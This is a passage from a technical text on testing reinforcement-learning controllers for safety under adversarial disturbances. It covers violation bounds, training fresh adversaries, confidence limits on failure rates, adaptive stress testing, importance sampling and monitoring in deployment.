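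Safety here is a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and its expected total over an episode, $J_u$, must be at least $b$. The cumulative violation over $M$ episodes is

$$V_M = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\{0,\ b - J_u(\pi_t, \mu_t)\}.$$

A good episode cannot cancel a bad one, as with the excess over a budget. The regret is the corresponding total for the task, the sum of how much lower each policy's worst-case reward is than that of the best safe policy.

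The theorem bounds both totals. Leaving out some constants, the violation bound is

$$V_M = O\left((\beta_M C)^H\, H^{1.5} \sqrt{M\, \Gamma_M}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $\beta_M$ is the width of the model's error bars, $\Gamma_M$ measures how hard the physics is to learn, and $C$ grows with how sharply the physics and the policies respond to small changes. If $\beta_M$ and $\Gamma_M$ grow slowly enough, the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero.

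The total can still grow without limit. If it were $10\sqrt{M}$ after $M$ episodes, it would rise from 100 after 100 episodes to 1,000 after 10,000, while the average dropped from 1 to 0.1. The bound also does not limit the violation in any one episode, so it does not rule out a serious accident early on. It covers only violations against the adversary the algorithm chose, and it measures them as expected totals, not actual falls.

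The proof assumes that the physics, the policies and the scores change smoothly, that the random noise is rarely large, and that every episode starts from the same state and has the same length. The most demanding assumption is that the true physics always lies within the model's error bars, which is hard to check for a neural network.

The factor $(\beta_M C)^H$ makes the bound very loose for long episodes. With $\beta_M C = 1.5$ and only 20 steps, the factor is about 3,300. Ignoring the other constants, the bound would exceed the largest possible violation for about the first 200 million episodes. The result therefore describes the long-run trend but gives no usable number for a real robot.

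The experiments used neural networks to approximate the optimisation that the theorem assumes is exact. During training, an adversary disturbed the speeds of a cart-pole and the angle and speed of a pendulum. On the cart-pole, RHC-UCRL stayed below the cost limit of 30, while an earlier version without a safety constraint persistently exceeded it after about 1,000 episodes. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is an easy one because the baseline ignores safety.

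A stricter guarantee requires every policy to meet the limit from the first episode. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that checking each new policy against many sampled versions of the physics achieves this with high probability. They also tested the method on a real robot. Designers must supply a prior model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the physics within that bound. The guarantee covers only the expected cost of each policy, and the setting has no adversary.

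## Test procedure and statistical confidence for a trained agent

An agent that completes 50 episodes under attack without a violation may be safe, but it may also have been lucky or faced a weak adversary. Running more episodes only makes luck a less likely explanation, so a sound procedure confirms that the adversary is strong before relying on the number of episodes.

### The steps of a test

Testers should freeze the whole controller before testing, including the task policy, the safety filter, the fallback policy and every threshold. If they adjust a threshold after a failure and test again, the final score is for a controller tuned to the test. They should also choose the checkpoint in advance. Chen and colleagues use the final checkpoint for almost every method in their benchmark, but for one they follow the method's own rule of selecting the best checkpoint. Such a rule gives a method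 an unfair advantage if testers use the test episodes to select the checkpoint.

Testers also need to choose the failure set, disturbance bound and starting states before anyone sees a result, because a tester who picks the bound afterwards can usually find one that the agent withstands. The starting states should vary. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) trained cart-pole controllers from random starts but tested them from a single one, with 25 runs per condition. Under a fixed push, runs from the same start differ only through any randomness left in the policy and simulator, so 25 runs may provide little more information than one.

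The tester then trains new adversaries against each frozen controller, with the same computing budget for every agent. The filter stays on during this training so the adversaries can learn where the filter reacts too late.

Simple rules and random disturbances can catch failures that a learned adversary misses, and they should include several patterns over time. In Glossop's tests, a sustained push did much more harm than white noise. Even a very large two-step pulse in the sensor readings affected none of the controllers, but a sawtooth pattern caused difficulty for all of them. Chen and colleagues include rules that rotate a two-dimensional command, for example by 90 degrees, or remove part of the command's motion towards the goal. The second rule mainly slows progress, so a rule that pushes the robot towards the nearest obstacle would be a better safety test.

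Every agent should run from the same starts and with the same random seeds, both undisturbed and under each disturbance. This pairing makes comparisons more precise. Suppose agent A fails in 20 of 200 episodes and agent B in 10. Treated as independent samples, these failure rates differ by about 1.9 standard errors, which is inconclusive. But if 9 of B's failures come from starts where A also fails, there are 11 starts where only A fails and 1 where only B does. Equally safe agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.6% of the time.

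Shared seeds work properly only if each source of randomness has its own stream of random numbers. If wind and sensor noise share a stream, one extra draw for agent A changes every later gust. When Chen and colleagues combine disturbances, they avoid this by giving each one a separate stream. A learned adversary will still push each agent differently, because it responds to what the agent does.

The report should then give results for each adversary and identify the worst one. An average depends on how many weak adversaries the tester included. If one adversary causes failures in 40% of episodes and nine others cause none, the average is 4%.

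### Why the adversary should be new

In the studies by Shefin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, every agent faced adversaries that one of the safest agents had already trained against.

Reusing one adversary tends to make every agent look safer than it is, because the adversary has not learned each agent's weaknesses. The agent that trained against it probably benefits most, so the ranking is likely to favour that agent. This bias is fairly clear in the first study, where AdvEx-RL's fallback policy had learned to oppose an adversary that was not then trained against it.

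The bias is less certain in the second study. DRAC's adversaries kept adapting to it during training, so they may target its remaining weaknesses more than those of the other algorithms, which would put DRAC at a disadvantage. The advantage DRAC gains from having trained against these adversaries is probably larger, but only a test with new adversaries could confirm this.

The violations in these tests still count, because a baseline that fails against an adversary trained with another agent is not robust within the bound if the adversary stayed within it. But the good record of the agent that trained against the adversary needs checking.

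Replaying old failures has a similar weakness, because an agent can learn to handle the situations it failed in during training and still fail in others. Uesato and colleagues restarted their simulated humanoid from poses that had led to falls during training. Across five agents, this method took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, compared with 33 for their learned search. One agent did not fall from any of the stored poses.

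If the frozen agent rarely fails, a new adversary may learn slowly because it gets almost no signal about which disturbances cause failures. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. This works only if the earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one. Rewarding the adversary for reducing the safety margin also gives it a signal before it causes its first failure.

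### Checking that the adversary is strong enough

Training the adversary from several random seeds shows how much its success depends on luck. If only one training run in five finds the most harmful attack, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. A wide spread in results between seeds is a reason to train more adversaries. If one adversary causes failures in 30% of episodes and the other four in 2%, there may well be a worse attack that none of them found.

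The tester can also check whether the adversary has trained long enough by plotting the failure rate against its training steps, then doubling the number of steps. If the rate is still rising, the adversary has not finished learning. A flat curve is less conclusive because the adversary may have settled on a mediocre attack, so this check does not replace training with several seeds.

The learned adversary should also do at least as much harm as the simple rules. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, made this comparison on a six-by-six grid, where an agent had to reach a corner without a collision. Two adversaries patrolled three or five cells near the goal, while a third learned how to cause collisions. The learning adversary was the most challenging, although it learned alongside the agent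 and did not face a frozen one. If a simple rule does more harm, as happened with one filter in the aircraft-pursuit tests, the learned adversary has failed to find the most harmful attack.

Testers can also attack an agent that has a known weakness, such as the same controller with its filter switched off. If the adversary's training method cannot expose that weakness, its failure to break the full controller is little evidence that the controller is robust.

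### How many episodes are enough

An agent with a failure probability of $p$ per episode completes $N$ independent episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $N$ clean episodes:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For 50 clean episodes the limit is 5.8%, and for 100 it is 3.0%. When some episodes fail, the limit is the largest $p$ that would produce so few failures at least 5% of the time. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general formula, which leads to these values:

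| Failures observed | Upper limit, 50 episodes | Upper limit, 100 episodes | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 473 |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6.2% | 628 |

Testers have to choose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose they plan 299 episodes, see one failure and extend the test to 473. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances.

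These limits apply only to the adversary used in the test and to starting states drawn the same way. An agent that completes 299 episodes without a failure against a weak adversary might still fail every time against a stronger one.

### Variation between episodes and between training runs

Retraining an algorithm with a different random seed produces a different agent, which may be much safer or much less safe. Uesato and colleagues tested five simulated driving agents and found that it took an average of 200 to 2,700 random episodes to find a crash, depending on the agent.

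Suppose a tester trains five agents and runs 100 episodes with each. Four agents never fail and the fifth fails 20 times. Pooling all 500 episodes gives a failure rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 6%. That interval is misleading because it treats the episodes as independent, when all the failures come from one agent. Treating each agent's failure rate as a single data point gives the same average but an interval from 0 to about 15%. This interval is also rough because the rates are very uneven.

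The relevant interval depends on the claim. A company that deploys one particular agent needs many episodes with that agent, and the other training runs are largely irrelevant. A claim about the training method needs many training runs, and more episodes per run cannot make up for too few runs. Even if all five agents are safe, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one, by the earlier formula with $N = 5$. After 20 safe runs, the limit is 14%.

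In their drawer-opening and humanoid tests, Chen and colleagues first average the 128 episodes of each training run, then report the mean and standard deviation across runs. This separates variation between runs from variation between episodes. But with only three runs per method, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. In their main comparison, all five runs use the same evaluation seed for their 20 episodes, so the 100 results per condition probably cover only 20 different starts.

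### The bias from picking the worst adversary

Reporting the worst of several adversaries exaggerates the failure rate if the same episodes are used both to pick the adversary and to measure its effect. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 10% against each of ten adversaries, and each adversary is tested over 100 episodes. The highest measured rate will be about 15% by chance alone.

This error makes the agent look less safe against that pool than it is, which is usually better than making it look safer. But it can distort comparisons between agents. An agent tested against 20 such adversaries would appear about 2 percentage points worse than an equally safe agent tested against five. Testers can avoid the bias by using one set of episodes to pick the worst adversary and a new set, with new starts and seeds, to measure the agent's failure rate against it.

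When the environment is random, counting a start as failed if any adversary causes a failure from it also inflates the failure rate. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing from every start, whichever adversary attacks, ten adversaries will produce at least one failure from about 40% of starts. The tester should therefore repeat the failed starts with new random seeds.

A claim that the agent passed needs no such correction. To show that the agent's failure rate is below 1% against every adversary, the tester needs 299 episodes without a failure against each one. If the true failure rate against any adversary is 1% or more, the agent has at most a 5% chance of completing that adversary's episodes without a failure, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test.

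### Why a search for failures does not give a failure probability

The failure rate under attack depends on how hard the adversary searches. Testers cannot use it to estimate the probability of failure in normal operation unless they also know how often the difficult situations occur there.

Adaptive stress testing brings in that information through a probability model of the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

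$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \text{ being a failure.}$$

The method trains an adversary whose reward at each step $t$ is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how likely disturbance $x_t$ is in state $s_t$. The adversary also receives a bonus for causing a failure. If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Because the logarithms are summed over the run, likely disturbances that cause a failure earn more reward than unlikely ones that do. Lee and colleagues used the method to find near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method can treat the simulator as a black box and control only its random seeds.

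The likelihood of a disturbance matters because a sufficiently extreme one can almost always cause a failure. For example, no driver could avoid an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing still tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

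A variant by Lee and colleagues may also help rule out unavoidable failures. It runs a new system and an old one in parallel and looks for likely disturbances that make only the new one fail. If both systems faced the same situation, the old system's success shows that the failure was avoidable.

The probability of the most likely failure can be much lower than the total probability of failure. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of a gust, and a drone crashes if it meets three or more gusts. The most likely crash sequence has exactly three gusts at particular steps, and its probability is 0.05%. But there are 120 ways to place three gusts, and sequences with more gusts also cause crashes, so the total crash probability is 7%. The search may also miss the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning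 reached more likely failures than tree search did, so using only tree search would have made the vehicle look safer.

### Estimating rare failure rates

Importance sampling turns a search for difficult cases into an estimate of the failure probability. The tester picks difficult starts more often than they occur in service, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i.$$

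$C_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of its start in service and in the test. Suppose 2% of starts in service are difficult, but the tester draws half of 1,000 starts from that group and sees ten failures, all in difficult starts. Each failure has a weight of $p(x_i)/q(x_i) = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04$, so the estimated failure rate in service is $10 \times 0.04/1000$, or 1 in 2,500.

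The estimate depends heavily on correctly identifying the difficult starts. A single failure among the easy starts would have a weight of $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$ and multiply the estimate by about six. If such failures exist but do not appear in the sample, the estimate is too low.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network on earlier versions of the agent to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. They sampled starting conditions in proportion to their ordinary probability times the square root of the predicted chance of failure, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid and 750 for the driving agent, compared with 510,000 and 11,000 for random testing. In case the predictions are poor, they suggest running random tests in parallel and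 using the random estimate if those tests produce at least several failures. This requires at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

Weighted failures also need a different confidence limit, because the formula behind the table above assumes that every episode counts equally. Dietrich and colleagues cap the weights by drawing a share $1-\alpha$ of starts from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With at least 95% confidence, the failure probability is then at most

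$$\hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7 \ln 40}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, this limit approached the true failure rate roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The ordinary limit approached it at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The weighted limit is a poor choice when there are no failures. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 failure-free episodes, it is 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for the same number in ordinary testing. It works better with larger samples that contain failures.

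Weighting episodes is harder when disturbances occur at every step than when only the start is difficult. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a network to score the risk of each candidate disturbance, such as 1,331 possible forces on a robot arm. They pick risky disturbances more often but give every other disturbance some chance of being picked. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, and they warn that it can become very large. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000, so one failure can dominate the estimate. One way to limit this is to run a fixed share $1-\alpha$ of whole episodes with ordinary disturbances and calculate the weights for the combined sample, which caps each episode's weight at $1/(1-\alpha)$.

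Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. If a drone comes within 4 metres of a wall on 10% of flights, within 2 metres on 10% of those, and hits the wall on 10% of those, it crashes on 1 flight in 1,000. The tester can estimate each 10% from a modest number of runs. The method needs a measure of closeness to failure, such as the safety margin, and works poorly if the only signal is whether the agent failed. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds on subset simulation for systems that can fail in several distinct ways.

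Estimating the probability of failure in service requires a realistic model of how often each disturbance occurs. Wind records can supply one for a drone. Deliberate attacks have no such frequency distribution, so a tester can report the failure rate under attack but not the probability of failure in service.

### What to measure in deployment

In deployment nobody controls the disturbance, but operators can estimate it. If the simulator's equation $f$ predicts the next state accurately, the part of the motion that the prediction does not explain is

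$$e_t = s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t, 0).$$

This residual includes model errors as well as outside forces, so a large value does not prove there was a gust. It is also unreliable if an attacker has falsified the sensor readings.

Logs of such measurements show whether the test covered realistic conditions, as the hardware logs did for the two-armed robot described earlier. Operators can also count the flights in which the disturbance exceeds the tested bound. If this never happens in 1,000 independent flights, the 95% upper limit for $q$ in the earlier formula, the probability of exceeding the bound, is 0.3% per flight.

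Violations are usually too rare for their count to show much about an agent's safety. If conditions are constant, the 95% upper limit after $T$ hours without a violation is about $3/T$ per hour, so 1,000 hours without a violation are compatible with one violation every 333 hours. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash. A software update changes the controller, so strictly speaking the count restarts after each update.

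Safety margins, filter interventions and recovery times provide information sooner because they vary even when no violation occurs. Operators should group these results by the size of the disturbance. A drone might complete 1,000 flights without a violation, but if only 12 of them were in strong wind, its failure rate in strong wind could still be as high as 22%. When a violation does occur, engineers can replay the logged disturbance in the simulator against the same frozen controller. If the controller fails there too, they can add the disturbance to the next test as a fixed rule. If it doesn't fail, the simulator or the log is probably missing something.
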